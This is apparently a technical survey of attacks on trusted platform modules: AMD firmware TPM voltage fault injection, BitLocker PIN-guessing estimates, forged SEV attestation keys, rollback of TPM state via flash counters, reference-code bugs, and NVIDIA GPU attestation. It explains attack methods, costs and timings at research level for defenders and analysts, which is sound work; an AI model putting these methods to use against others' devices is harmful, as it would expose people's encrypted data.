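The standard could in principle mix the PIN into the encryption. Jacob and colleagues point out that this would prevent useful policies in which a PIN is one of several ways to unlock the same secret. It might also require more computation than the slow processor in a discrete TPM can handle.

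BitLocker's default configuration uses no PIN, so the TPM is its only protection. The researchers extracted the Volume Master Key (VMK) from its sealed object and used it to decrypt the disk.

### Three machines, and a chip attacked before delivery

The complete attack worked on a Lenovo IdeaPad 5 Pro laptop with a Ryzen 5600H (Zen 3) and on an ASRock desktop motherboard with either a Ryzen 5600X (Zen 3) or a Ryzen 3600 (Zen 2). The researchers adapted the attack to each system within a few hours. Three systems are a small sample, but they include both processor generations that share this TPM design.

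The equipment cost about $195, including $120 for spring-loaded test probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, Jacob and colleagues needed two to three hours to attack a new device. Repeating the attack on the same processor took about 15 minutes, because they already had its secret and only had to copy the flash chip and decrypt the contents.

The short repeat attack also matters to buyers of new computers. Someone who handles a laptop before it reaches its user, in a warehouse or a company's IT department, could extract the processor's secret, restore the original firmware and send the laptop on. The user then turns on BitLocker, and the TPM creates new keys. Months later, the attacker needs only a copy of the flash chip's contents and the disk. Reinstalling Windows or clearing the TPM should not help, because the TPM would encrypt its new state with keys derived from the same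 secret. In some cases privileged software can read the flash chip, so the attacker may not need to open the case on the later visit.

Zen 1 and Zen+ processors are probably easier targets, because their ROM boot loader has a bug that lets an attacker take control by writing suitable data to the flash chip, without any voltage drop. Jacob and colleagues also extracted the chip secret from these processors, but they did not decode the older TPM's storage format, so they have not shown a complete attack on it.

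### What a PIN still protects

When BitLocker uses a PIN, the sealed object contains the VMK encrypted with a key derived from the PIN. To derive that key, BitLocker combines the PIN with a random value and hashes the result about a million times, which slows down guessing. An attacker who has broken the TPM still has to guess the PIN, but can do so on a fast computer of their own.

Jacob and colleagues compared this with a discrete TPM, which still allows only one guess every ten minutes. They assumed the attacker could test 1,000 PINs a second on one graphics card.

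| PIN or password | Assumed number of guesses | Compromised firmware TPM | Discrete TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 2⁹ (512) | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 10 digits | 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) | 33 seconds | 7.3 months |
| 10 characters | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34 minutes | 41 years |
| 20 characters | 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) | 2.1 years | 1.3 million years |

The numbers of guesses come from a 2013 guideline by the US standards institute NIST, which estimates how predictable people are when they choose a password, so a four-digit PIN counts as 512 possibilities instead of 10,000. The table therefore underestimates the time needed to guess a randomly chosen PIN. Trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take ten seconds on the graphics card and 69 days on the discrete TPM. For ten random digits, the graphics card would need up to 116 days instead of 33 seconds. But an attacker with a hundred graphics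 cards could reduce the 2.1 years in the last row to about eight days.

*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) reports that in its tests, Windows required a start-up PIN of at least six digits unless an administrator changed the rule. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker can try every six-digit PIN in less than 17 minutes. BitLocker also accepts letters, but an administrator has to enable one policy setting to allow start-up PINs and another to allow letters in them. Jacob and colleagues wanted Microsoft to recommend a passphrase whenever it detects a firmware TPM.

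Tom's Hardware wrote in the headline of *AMD TPM Exploit* that the attack "defeats BitLocker". That claim is true for the default configuration and nearly true for a short PIN, but not for a long random passphrase.

The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll, which sets up encrypted disks to unlock with a TPM or other security device, gave no such protection when the researchers examined it. It sealed a random secret that directly unlocked the disk, and the PIN was only a condition for the TPM to check. An attacker who decrypted the TPM's state could therefore unlock the disk without guessing the PIN, so a strong passphrase protected its users less than it protected BitLocker users.

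Jacob and colleagues proposed including the PIN in the passphrase that unlocks the disk, and the maintainers responded quickly to discuss solutions. It is less clear whether they adopted one. In a 2026 Hacker News comment, the user pregnenolone wrote that the tool still does not make the disk's key depend on the PIN, and linked to an existing proposal, pull request 27502. The comment is weak evidence, but nothing in the tool's documentation contradicts it. According to an older systemd manual, wrong PINs count towards the TPM's lockout. This confirms that the TPM checks the PIN, but not whether the encryption also uses it. When the tool is used with an AMD firmware TPM, even a long PIN may therefore not withstand the attack.

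### Why AMD cannot patch the affected chips

AMD responded on 8 August 2023 with bulletin AMD-SB-4005, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*. The bulletin rates the flaw, CVE-2023-20589, as high severity and lists affected Ryzen and Athlon processors based on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. Some of these have model numbers in the 7000s, so a high number does not mean that a processor is safe. Tenable's *CVE-2023-20589* (2023) scores the flaw 6.8 out of 10, or medium, taking into account that the attacker needs physical access.

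The bulletin includes no firmware update. According to AMD, the attack works only on individual units and requires prolonged physical access. AMD also says physical attacks are outside the threat model for these products. It believes PC makers could add protection on machines with a separate security controller, and recommends that they investigate whether this is feasible.

AMD could not repair the underlying fault with an update, because the vulnerable comparison is in read-only memory and runs before any firmware that AMD can replace. AMD could change how the TPM derives its storage keys, but an attacker could analyse the new method and repeat it because, as Jacob and colleagues note, their attack can reach every secret that the Secure Processor's firmware can use. Hiding the connections on the motherboard would not help much either, since an attacker could disturb other parts of the power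 supply.

Buhren and Krachenfels suggest that new processors could include circuits that detect sudden voltage changes, and boot code that repeats important checks so that one wrong result is not enough to get past them. They do not think authenticating the commands to the voltage regulator would help, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator into the processor would not be enough either, since researchers have also caused faults in modern processors with electromagnetic pulses.

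In August 2022, Intel described fault-detection circuits it had added to its Management Engine, which runs Intel's firmware TPM. Jacob and colleagues regard such circuits as the kind of protection AMD needs, but they did not test Intel's. Buhren and Krachenfels had warned earlier that a detector may miss some shapes of voltage drop, so the presence of these circuits doesn't establish that Intel's processors resist the attack.

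There is similarly little evidence about AMD's later generations. The bulletin lists no products based on Zen 4 or later, but AMD doesn't say whether it changed the boot code, added detection circuits or tested those chips. Werling and colleagues examined newer AMD machines, up to Zen 5, in 2026, but they attacked the TPM's lockout counters by restoring old contents of the flash chip, not by disturbing the processor's voltage. Their work doesn't show whether the 2021 glitch, or a variation of it, would succeed on Zen 4 or Zen 5.

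### From the TPM's state to a false quote

Jacob and colleagues unsealed secrets, but they did not report extracting an attestation key or presenting a false quote to a verifier. The claim that the attack makes both possible is a well-supported inference.

An attestation key is a TPM object. If the TPM stores the key externally, it has the same encrypted format as the objects the researchers decrypted, and they explain that the decrypted part of a key object contains the private key. If the TPM keeps the key in permanent memory, it is in the state they decrypted. In both cases the attacker should be able to copy the key and sign any PCR values together with the verifier's fresh number. The third condition for believing a quote, that the attestation key exists only inside the TPM, then fails. The attacker also writes the rest of the signed statement, including the reset count and firmware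 version, so checking those doesn't help the verifier.

The endorsement key is probably exposed as well. TPMs normally derive it from a seed, and Microsoft's hardware requirements, which Werling and colleagues quote, list seeds among the data that a TPM may store in external memory. An attacker who can compute the endorsement key can pass a certificate authority's test of a new attestation key, and so obtain a valid certificate for a key created on any computer. Jacob and colleagues do not report recovering an endorsement key, but their general finding about the Secure Processor's secrets should apply to it if AMD's firmware TPM can use it.

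A stolen key would also be harder to replace than after TPM-Fail, because an affected AMD processor would protect any new key with the same chip secret that the attacker already has.

AMD's point about physical access to individual units is reasonable for lost laptops, since a thief has to attack each one separately. It is much less reassuring for remote attestation, because a dishonest owner can keep the machine open on a workbench for a week. Unless the verifier knows which TPM belongs to which machine, the owner can use the keys from that one processor to impersonate many other machines.

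### Forged reports for encrypted virtual machines

Buhren and Krachenfels had already extracted attestation keys from another AMD feature, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), in 2021. Cloud customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. SEV encrypts each virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider's administrators cannot read it. The Secure Processor manages the encryption keys and signs attestation reports, which the customer uses to check how a virtual machine started and on what platform. A report has much the same purpose as a TPM quote, but the chip signs it directly with its own endorsement key, which AMD certifies.

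An attacker can mislead the customer without stealing this key. On a Zen 2 server, the researchers installed altered SEV firmware that ignored the customer's ban on debugging, which let them decrypt a virtual machine's memory. The measurement in an attestation report covers the virtual machine's initial contents but not the SEV firmware's code, so replacing the firmware does not change the measurement. The customer would receive a correctly signed report with the expected measurement from a server running the altered firmware.

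An attacker who steals an endorsement key can use it to sign any attestation report on an ordinary computer. The researchers extracted the secrets behind the endorsement keys of all three Epyc processors and used them to calculate the keys. As proof, they signed their paper's title and published the signatures, which anyone can verify with the public keys on AMD's certificate server.

An attacker can buy a processor, extract its key and use it against a virtual machine on a cloud server that they never touch. Buhren and Krachenfels describe how a dishonest administrator could do this when a provider moves virtual machines between servers. In SEV-SNP, the version of SEV introduced with Zen 3, a helper program called a migration agent can receive the key to a virtual machine's exported memory. With the extracted key, the administrator would forge a report that makes a malicious agent look genuine,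 and the agent would decrypt the memory. The researchers proved that they had the signing keys but did not carry out the migration attack on SEV-SNP.

On earlier versions of SEV, the stolen key also has to come from the same processor generation as the target, and the provider's own certificate authority may have to approve it. Administrators routinely request that approval when they add a server, so it would not necessarily stop an attacker who is an administrator.

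AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen keys in SEV-SNP by making the endorsement key depend on the firmware's version. The processor starts with a secret for version 255, the highest possible, and applies a hash function *H* once for each version below that. For version *v*, the secret is

$$S_v = H^{255-v}(S_{255})$$

where the exponent is the number of times the function is applied. Firmware that has the secret for version 7 can hash it once more to get the one for version 6, but cannot work backwards to version 8, because nobody can invert the hash. AMD repeats the procedure for the version numbers of the other firmware components, then derives the signing key from the final result. If an attacker steals a key through a bug in version 7, AMD can release version 8, and customers can refuse reports signed with anything older.

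The voltage attack defeats this scheme because the version number is a field in the firmware file. AMD's signature normally prevents anyone from changing it, but an attacker who has made the processor accept a false root key can sign a file with any version number. Buhren and Krachenfels labelled their own program as version 255, so the ROM boot loader gave it the secrets for the highest version. From these they could calculate the Zen 3 chip's endorsement key for every combination of firmware versions, including versions AMD had not yet written.

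The researchers concluded that SEV's remote attestation "must be considered broken" on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 Epyc processors. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. A customer cannot tell from an attestation report whether someone has extracted the key that signed it, and new firmware cannot change the chip's secret. The customer can either refuse all reports from these processors or trust that the provider's staff have not used a stolen key. If the customer accepts the reports, attestation no longer protects against the administrators SEV was meant to keep out.

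For future chips, Buhren and Krachenfels propose deriving the endorsement key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number, much as the Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) does. An attacker's program would then receive secrets unique to that program, which it couldn't use to imitate AMD's firmware. But every update would change the key, even one that fixes no security problem, and newer firmware could no longer derive the keys of older versions, which SEV-SNP currently allows for compatibility. The boot loader would also have to compute the hash correctly, and a well-timed voltage drop might disrupt that calculation too.

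## Rolling back a firmware TPM's stored state, and the choice between discrete and firmware TPMs

The voltage attack on AMD's processors decrypted the file where a firmware TPM keeps its state. An attacker who can't decrypt that file may still be able to roll it back by copying it, using the TPM, and then restoring the copy. The restored file is genuine, but its count of wrong PIN entries is out of date. In *Hello Again*, Werling and colleagues used rollbacks to guess PINs on locked Windows machines 41 to 341 times faster than Microsoft's documented limit allows.

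### Why the state is outside the processor

A TPM must keep some data while the power is off, including the seeds from which it derives keys and the number of recent wrong PINs. A discrete TPM has permanent memory for this in its own chip. The main processor has almost none, because the manufacturing processes for fast processors are poorly suited to flash memory. Its fuses can each store one bit permanently, but a counter that changes with every wrong PIN would soon use them up. The firmware TPMs of AMD, Intel and Microsoft therefore keep their state in the motherboard's flash chip, next to the PC's start-up firmware.

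Encryption and an authentication code stop anyone with access to the flash chip from reading the state or changing it unnoticed. But neither shows how old the data is, so a file that was valid last week still decrypts and passes the integrity check today.

Microsoft foresaw the problem. Werling and colleagues found that, from October 2020, its hardware requirements for Windows 10 included rollback resistance for any TPM with external storage if the platform had suitable hardware. The Windows 11 requirements apply the rule to certain platforms, including AMD's from Zen 2 (the 4000 series) onwards, and manufacturers can choose the method.

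### A counter that should only go up

One method is the Replay Protected Monotonic Counter (RPMC), a feature of some flash chips. The chip holds a number that the processor can raise by one but cannot lower. Intel published the design in 2013, and JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, adopted it in 2021.

Suppose the counter and the number in the TPM's stored state are both 57. After a wrong PIN, the TPM writes a new state numbered 58 and the processor advances the counter to 58. If someone later restores the old state, the processor rejects it because its number doesn't match the counter.

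The processor and the flash chip communicate over an exposed bus, so they need a way to authenticate their messages:

1. During manufacture, the two chips receive a shared root key, which the flash chip normally accepts only once.
2. At each start, the processor sends the flash chip a short value. Both combine it with the root key to calculate a temporary session key.
3. To advance the counter, the processor sends a command containing the current count and an authentication code made with the session key.
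4. To read the counter, the processor sends a random tag. The flash chip returns the tag, the count, and an authentication code covering both. The tag stops an attacker from reusing an old reply.

The flash chip authenticates its reply in step 4 but not in step 3, where it only reports success. The processor therefore has to read the counter after each increase to be sure that it changed.

### How the old copies got through

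Werling and colleagues first tried the simplest rollback on nine computers. They copied the flash chip's contents, changed the TPM's state (for instance, by entering a wrong PIN), and wrote the old copy back. Seven machines detected the rollback. Their TPMs discarded the state and started afresh, so Windows required the BitLocker recovery key, which a thief would not have.

The other two were AMD desktops whose flash chips lacked RPMC. One had a Zen 2 processor on an ASUS motherboard from 2019, and the other had a Zen 5 processor on an MSI motherboard from 2024. On both, the researchers restored the old count of wrong PINs using only an ordinary flash programmer. Three Intel machines without RPMC detected the same rollback, apparently because Intel's Management Engine has its own timer-based counter.

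Two desktops are a small sample, but they suggest that AMD processors have no rollback protection of their own. In the conference version of the paper, the researchers had assumed the opposite because they had classed a Lenovo laptop as lacking RPMC. They later discovered that its flash chip used the same commands under another name.

On machines with working counters, the attack took more effort. The researchers removed the flash chip and reconnected it through their own small circuit board, which could pass on messages, block them or answer them itself. They found two ways to use the board.

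The first attack exploits AMD's failure to read the counter after advancing it, a flaw listed as CVE-2026-43613. The added board blocks the command to advance the counter and reports success. At the next start, the processor reads the counter and receives a correctly authenticated value of 57, because the counter never moved. That value matches the old file, which the board has meanwhile restored. The attacker needs no keys, and the method should work with any brand of flash chip. The researchers demonstrated it on an HP OmniBook 3, a 2025 laptop with a GigaDevice chip. They expect it to work against Microsoft's Pluton security processor too, because they saw that Pluton, when serving as the TPM, also advanced the counter without reading it afterward.

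The second attack exploits a flaw in Winbond's flash chips. The chips appear to calculate the session key in the same memory that holds replies to the processor, and normally to clear it before anyone can read it. Briefly lowering the chip's supply voltage stopped it from clearing the key, which it then sent in its next reply. Once the researchers had tuned the timing, extracting the key took about a second. An attacker with the key can forge a reply containing any count.

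Intel's processors make the Winbond flaw easier to exploit. They read the counter after each increase, but they send the same value in step 2 at every start, so the session key never changes. One successful voltage drop therefore gives the attacker a key that keeps working on that machine permanently. The researchers demonstrated this on a Framework Laptop 13.

### Calculated worst cases and measured runs

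One demonstration targeted BitLocker's start-up PIN, and the other a Windows Hello PIN, which unlocks the login screen after Windows has started and can also unlock keys used to sign in to an employer's services.

Werling and colleagues calculated how long it would take to try every PIN of a given length:

| PIN length | Normal limit of one guess per 10 minutes | Rollback, Windows Hello | Rollback, BitLocker |
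|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 digits | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |
| 8 digits | 1,903 years | 46 years | 6 years |

On the researchers' test systems, BitLocker accepted a four-digit PIN only if an administrator had lowered the minimum.

The experiments were much shorter. On the HP laptop, the equipment tried 236 Hello PINs, from 1000 to 1235, in 57 minutes, not counting 22 minutes spent on a stuck script. On the Framework laptop, it tried 236 BitLocker PINs, from 123222 to 123457, in 6 minutes 55 seconds. The researchers started each series close to the correct PIN, which came last, so these runs show how fast the equipment can guess and that the lockout does not return, but not that a thief could find an unknown PIN in an hour.

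BitLocker was quicker to attack than the Windows login screen because it allows 32 guesses before the TPM's limit applies, while the login screen allows five before it requires a restart. A round of 32 guesses and a restart took just under a minute.

At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take 31,250 restarts. Nobody has reported a run of that length, and the hardware might fail before the end. During the research, a faulty supply voltage destroyed the Framework laptop's flash chip. The processor would not accept a replacement with a different root key, so the laptop was unusable. But finding a randomly chosen PIN would take half as many attempts on average, or about ten days. The paper's conclusion calls 20 days the "expected time", but it is the worst case.

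The figure of 19 years assumes Microsoft's documented limit on guesses, but the TPMs in three of the test laptops, including the Framework, allowed only one guess every two hours once Windows had set them up. At that rate, guessing a six-digit PIN would take up to 228 years without a rollback. With a rollback it still takes 20 days, because the attack avoids the delay whatever its length.

Rollback is slower than the voltage attack on Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors because the real TPM still has to check every guess. Rollback also doesn't reveal the TPM's keys. But it works on newer processors and on some Intel machines, where nobody has demonstrated the voltage attack.

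### Repairs, and who has promised them

The researchers told AMD about the unchecked counter in February 2026. According to unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026), AMD published a bulletin on 17 November that rates the flaw 5.1 out of 10 and covers certain Ryzen, Ryzen AI, Athlon and Epyc processors. AMD aims to release firmware fixes between November 2026 and February 2027, depending on the product. *Откат чипа флеш-памяти сдвинул худший перебор 6-значного PIN BitLocker* gives the same dates and the bulletin's number, AMD-SB-7079.

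AMD expects to deliver its fixes on those dates, but PC owners will have to wait longer. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* notes that each computer maker has to build AMD's code into new firmware for each model, and that many affected models are probably out of support. Werling and colleagues add that the update must also stop anyone from reinstalling older firmware, for example by burning fuses. Otherwise an attacker could downgrade the firmware and carry out the same attack.

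AMD's fix will probably not help desktops without RPMC, because they have no counter to read. The researchers reported that problem to AMD only in November 2026, and AMD has not announced a fix for it. On some AMD machines running Linux, the update program fwupd can show whether the machine uses RPMC. Until the fixes arrive, owners can use that result only to learn which of the two attacks applies.

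Winbond has known since January 2025 that voltage drops affect its chips, and since April 2026 that these drops expose the key. It says it is evaluating the problem, "possibly including a silicon revision", but has given no date. The researchers believe only new chips can fix it. Winbond makes more than a quarter of this type of flash memory, but that share includes chips without counters, so it doesn't show how many PCs are vulnerable.

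Intel said on 16 November that the research "did not demonstrate a vulnerability in an Intel component", according to TechRadar. This is accurate for the key leak, which is in Winbond's chip. Intel classes its own unchanging session key as a weakness. The researchers accept that description and suggest that Intel switch machines with Winbond chips back to its older timer-based protection.

Microsoft rated the Hello attack as moderate and assigned no CVE number, but promised to raise the recommended minimum for Hello PINs to six digits. TechRadar found that a test version of Windows 11 already suggests six digits for personal accounts, though users can still choose four. The same version no longer rejects predictable sequences of numbers, which weakens the change. For BitLocker, the researchers recommend eight digits instead of six, because two more digits multiply the attacker's work by a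 hundred.

### What else an old copy might restore

Werling and colleagues tested the lockout counter. The stored state also contains other data, and the consequences described here are inferred from how TPMs and PC firmware work, not from experiments.

A rollback does not directly change the boot measurements in a quote. The PCRs lose their contents when the power goes off and the machine refills them at the next start, so the flash chip holds no old PCR values to restore.

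The count of TPM resets is different because the TPM has to keep it between starts. A verifier might use the count to detect an attacker who resets only the TPM and replays the approved measurements. If this attack works on a firmware TPM, the attacker could first restore a file with a lower count, so that the count looks normal after the reset. The count is therefore weaker evidence on a machine that accepts old state.

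Clearing a TPM may also be reversible. When an owner clears a TPM before selling a computer, the TPM replaces the seed that protects sealed objects. Someone who copied the flash chip earlier could restore the old seed and, with a copy of the old disk, try to unseal the disk's key. They would still have to meet the original conditions, such as entering the right PIN. A rollback could also defeat programs that use a counter inside the TPM to recognise old copies of their own data, because an attacker could restore the data and the counter together.

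The researchers say that PCs also use RPMC to protect sensitive firmware settings, such as whether secure boot is on. The list of forbidden boot software also has to survive a restart. An attacker who restored an older list might be able to start a boot manager that Microsoft has since revoked. Measured boot would record the older list in PCR 7, which covers the secure boot settings, but a verifier would detect the change only if it had stopped accepting the old PCR value.

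A more serious case would be a processor that used an RPMC to reject any firmware with a version number lower than the counter's value, though Werling and colleagues found no PC that did this. They found that the counters on the Winbond, Macronix and GigaDevice chips returned to zero after about 4.3 billion increases, which would make all old firmware versions acceptable again. Macronix calculated that this would take about 680 years in use, but the researchers did it in about six weeks on a separate chip by increasing the counter as fast as they could.

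### Software flaws in TPM code

A firmware TPM is a program, so an attacker may also exploit ordinary programming errors. In 2018 Cfir Cohen disclosed one in AMD's TPM code. As Jacob and colleagues describe it, a TPM command could carry more data than the program had reserved space for, and the excess overwrote memory that determined which instruction ran next. This could let an attacker take control of the TPM program without touching the hardware. AMD fixed the error with a firmware update.

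Other errors were in the Trusted Computing Group's sample code, so several products could inherit them. In 2023 the security firm Quarkslab reported two in the routine that decrypts commands, which can be encrypted to protect against eavesdropping on the bus. CVE-2023-1017 let an attacker write two bytes past the end of a command, which could crash the TPM or possibly let the attacker run code in it. CVE-2023-1018 let an attacker read two bytes past the end.

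CVE-2025-2884 allowed a much larger read. Techzine's *AMD releases security update for Ryzen CPUs with TPM vulnerability* reports that an attacker could obtain up to 65,535 bytes from beyond the intended memory area, and that AMD released corrected firmware for its Ryzen 7000, 8000 and 9000 series. Techzine says the attacker needs physical access to the device, but AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* says ordinary programs can trigger the flaw, which makes it more serious.

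The same code contained the August 2026 flaw that let an attacker pass off an outside key as the TPM's own. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains that the code did not erase a memory slot before reusing it. An attacker could load an outside key into the slot, remove it, and start a different operation there. The outside key's name remained in the slot, so the TPM treated it as the name of one of its own objects.

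A certificate authority can prevent this even before the TPM is updated, by using a newer certification procedure and comparing two names that the TPM reports for a key. One name identifies the key itself, and the other also reflects the key's place in the TPM's tree of keys. The two match only if the key came from outside the TPM. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists firmware updates for the company's own TPMs.

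The CERT Coordination Center quotes the maintainer of libtpms, a software TPM based on the sample code, as saying that a fix for another flaw, catalogued in 2021, had also removed this error from libtpms. The error remained in the sample code for about five more years.

Discrete TPMs may have these flaws too, because their makers may use the same sample code. But a firmware TPM also depends on the other software in the security processor.

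### Discrete or firmware

In 2023 Jacob and colleagues preferred discrete TPMs for most purposes. To their knowledge, nobody had extracted the complete state of a discrete TPM, so it was the better place for private keys that must never leave the chip. Discrete TPMs also still limited PIN guesses, while the researchers' attack removed that limit from AMD's firmware TPMs. For BitLocker without a PIN, however, they considered a firmware TPM safer because their voltage attack was harder than sniffing a discrete TPM's bus.

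Two years later, two of the same researchers, Christian Werling and Jean-Pierre Seifert, took a different position in *Not Discrete Enough*, which called any TPM inside the main chip superior to a discrete one. The paper's main evidence was its own reset and replay attack. Dell, which puts discrete TPMs in its business PCs, defends them with its arguments about preparation for each model and encrypted sessions.

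These positions partly concern different attackers, and the published attacks differ widely in what they require and what they give the attacker. In this table, "yes" under false quotes means that the attack gives the attacker what they need to produce a false quote, though in most cases the researchers did not present a false quote to a verifier.

| Attack | Access | Equipment cost | Time | What the attacker gains | False quotes? | Can an update fix it? |
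|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-Fail | Software on the machine, or a fast network | None | 4 minutes to 5 hours | A signing key | Yes, with an elliptic-curve attestation key | Yes, but the owner must replace the keys |
| Bus sniffing | Opened case | Under $10 to about €300 | Under a minute to a few hours, after preparation | BitLocker key | No | Yes, if Windows encrypts the traffic |
| Reset during sleep | Administrator | None | Not reported | Approved PCR values | Yes | Yes, from each PC maker |
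| Electrical reset and replay | Opened case, and starting another system | $0–5 | Under 10 minutes | BitLocker key | Yes | No |
| False first measurement | Ability to rewrite the firmware | None | Not reported | Hidden firmware changes | Yes | Partly; newer PCs protect the first code |
| Old boot manager | Physical access, case closed | No special equipment | A few minutes | Decrypted disk | No, if the verifier checks PCR 4 | Yes, by blocking old versions |
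| Voltage attack on AMD Zen 2 and 3 | Opened case | About $195 | 2–3 hours, then 15 minutes to repeat | The TPM's whole stored state | Yes | No |
| State rollback | Opened case | Low; total not published | Up to 20 days for a six-digit BitLocker PIN | More PIN guesses | Not by itself | On AMD with RPMC, yes; on Winbond chips, no |
| Reused memory slot | Administrator | None | Not reported | A certificate for an outside key | Yes | Yes |

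For a stolen laptop with no start-up PIN, the 2025 paper's argument for firmware TPMs is stronger, and the 2023 paper had already conceded the point. A thief can get the disk key from a discrete TPM in minutes with a few dollars' worth of equipment. Attacking a vulnerable AMD processor takes hours and more skill, and many other firmware TPMs have no published attack of this kind. Rollback doesn't help the thief, because there is no PIN to guess. Dell's encrypted sessions would not change the result, because they prevent sniffing but not a reset. The attack that uses the old boot manager works against either kind of TPM.

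A short PIN reverses the result, because sniffing and resetting then give the thief nothing, and a discrete TPM still limits guesses. On a Zen 2 or Zen 3 machine, the voltage attack lets the thief try every six-digit PIN in under 17 minutes. Newer AMD machines, and Intel machines with Winbond counters, may withstand guessing for 20 days. The 2026 results therefore support the advice from 2023. Werling and colleagues now write that RPMC partly undoes the advantage of a firmware TPM, because it puts the lockout counter's protection back on an exposed bus.

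The 2025 paper also recommends adding a PIN to discrete TPMs. Published evidence suggests that a discrete TPM with a PIN protects better against a thief than a firmware TPM does, except on machines that resist both the voltage attack and rollback. Intel computers with timer-based counters are an example, although nobody has reported a determined attempt to defeat those counters. An unattended server usually can't use a PIN, so a discrete TPM there is as weak as one in a laptop without a PIN.

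Against malicious software, whether a TPM is discrete or firmware matters less than its code. Jacob and colleagues were right that a full extraction was different from earlier attacks, but TPM-Fail and ROCA had already exposed private keys from discrete chips. They also overlooked an older physical attack. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he could read secrets from an Infineon chip used in TPMs by opening it and probing its circuits. His attack took months and required laboratory equipment, so it is hardly comparable to one that needs only a $195 kit, but it means that "never extracted" is too strong even for discrete chips.

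An owner who wants to deceive a verifier can reset a discrete TPM within minutes, but needs that chip for every false quote, and the reset shows in the chip's reset count. Breaking a vulnerable AMD processor takes longer, but should give the owner a key that works on any computer and leaves no such trace. A firmware TPM in a processor that nobody has broken prevents both attacks.

Whether a verifier should prefer firmware TPMs thus depends on how likely it is that someone has broken the processor that hosts them. The verifier can judge this separately for each implementation. In response to one of the 2026 flaws, the Trusted Computing Group suggests that verifiers keep a list of acceptable TPM implementations, since the endorsement certificate gives the factory firmware version. A verifier could use a similar list to exclude the AMD generations with the voltage flaw, if their certificates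 distinguish them from later generations.

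## How AI accelerators prove which firmware they run

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA makes most of those. An accelerator works alongside a server's main processor and contains several small processors that run their own firmware.

The server's TPM normally holds no direct measurement of an accelerator's firmware, because the start-up code mostly measures what the main processor is about to run. A recent data-centre GPU can supply the missing evidence itself, because it has its own root of trust and signing keys. To check the whole machine, a verifier then needs two signed statements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), these are an attestation report from the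 GPU and a quote from the main processor that covers the customer's virtual machine.

### Keys and start-up in an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's attestation is part of confidential computing, which the company first offered on its H100 GPU. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect a customer's data and programs from whoever operates the machine. The main processor isolates the customer's virtual machine using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Before the virtual machine sends any data to the GPU, it needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware.

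According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses in each H100 during manufacture, keeps the matching public key, and destroys every other copy of the private key. Customers have to trust NVIDIA's account of this process.

Most of the firmware is closed, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University had to reconstruct how the GPU starts. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted the traffic between an H100 and its driver (the software through which the operating system controls the GPU) and compared it with NVIDIA's patents and public statements. They describe this sequence:

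1. A program in read-only memory starts the GPU's Foundation Security Processor and checks NVIDIA's signature on that processor's firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks it too.
2. The driver offers the GPU further firmware, which NVIDIA usually ships with the driver and which sits in the server's unprotected memory.
3. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first piece of this firmware and checks NVIDIA's signature before running it.
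4. That piece loads and checks the main control program, which then runs the GPU System Processor.

The server therefore supplies much of the GPU's firmware at each start, but the GPU rejects anything that NVIDIA did not sign. As with the old Windows boot managers, a signature alone does not show which version is running, so the GPU also measures its firmware.

The GPU includes the measurements in its attestation report and combines some of them with its fused secret to derive the attestation key that signs the report. This key stays the same across full resets unless the measured firmware changes. The fused identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. A TPM needs a separate exchange with a certificate authority to certify its attestation key, because its endorsement key usually cannot sign.

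Gu and colleagues could not determine which internal processor produces the report. It is the Foundation Security Processor according to a 2023 conference talk, but SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents. Both are inside the part of the GPU that a customer has to trust anyway, so the researchers think the difference does not matter for security, but the conflict shows how little an outsider can confirm about the design.

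### One attestation from challenge to verdict

The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets one component request another's certificates and signed measurements. SPDM also lets the two sides agree on encryption keys over a connection that others can read. On an H100, they use it to create a shared secret and derive separate keys for each kind of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys.

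As an example, suppose that a customer rents a virtual machine with one H100. The GPU has driver version 550.90.07 and video BIOS version 96.00.9F.00.01, which are the sample values in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The video BIOS is the start-up firmware stored on the card. Attestation then proceeds as follows:

1. Software in the virtual machine generates a random nonce of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU through the driver.
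2. The GPU puts the nonce in a report with 64 measurement records and data identifying the driver and video BIOS. It signs the report with its attestation key.
3. The software collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and identity key, and the driver supplies three more that lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
4. The verifier replaces the supplied root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
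5. The verifier checks the report's signature and confirms that the nonce is the one sent in step 1.
6. It downloads two files of reference values, one for driver 550.90.07 and one for video BIOS 96.00.9F.00.01, and checks NVIDIA's signature on each.
7. It compares the measurements with the permitted values. If they all match, the GPU passes.

In the words of *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes the same process, the GPU is then "assumed to be in an expected state".

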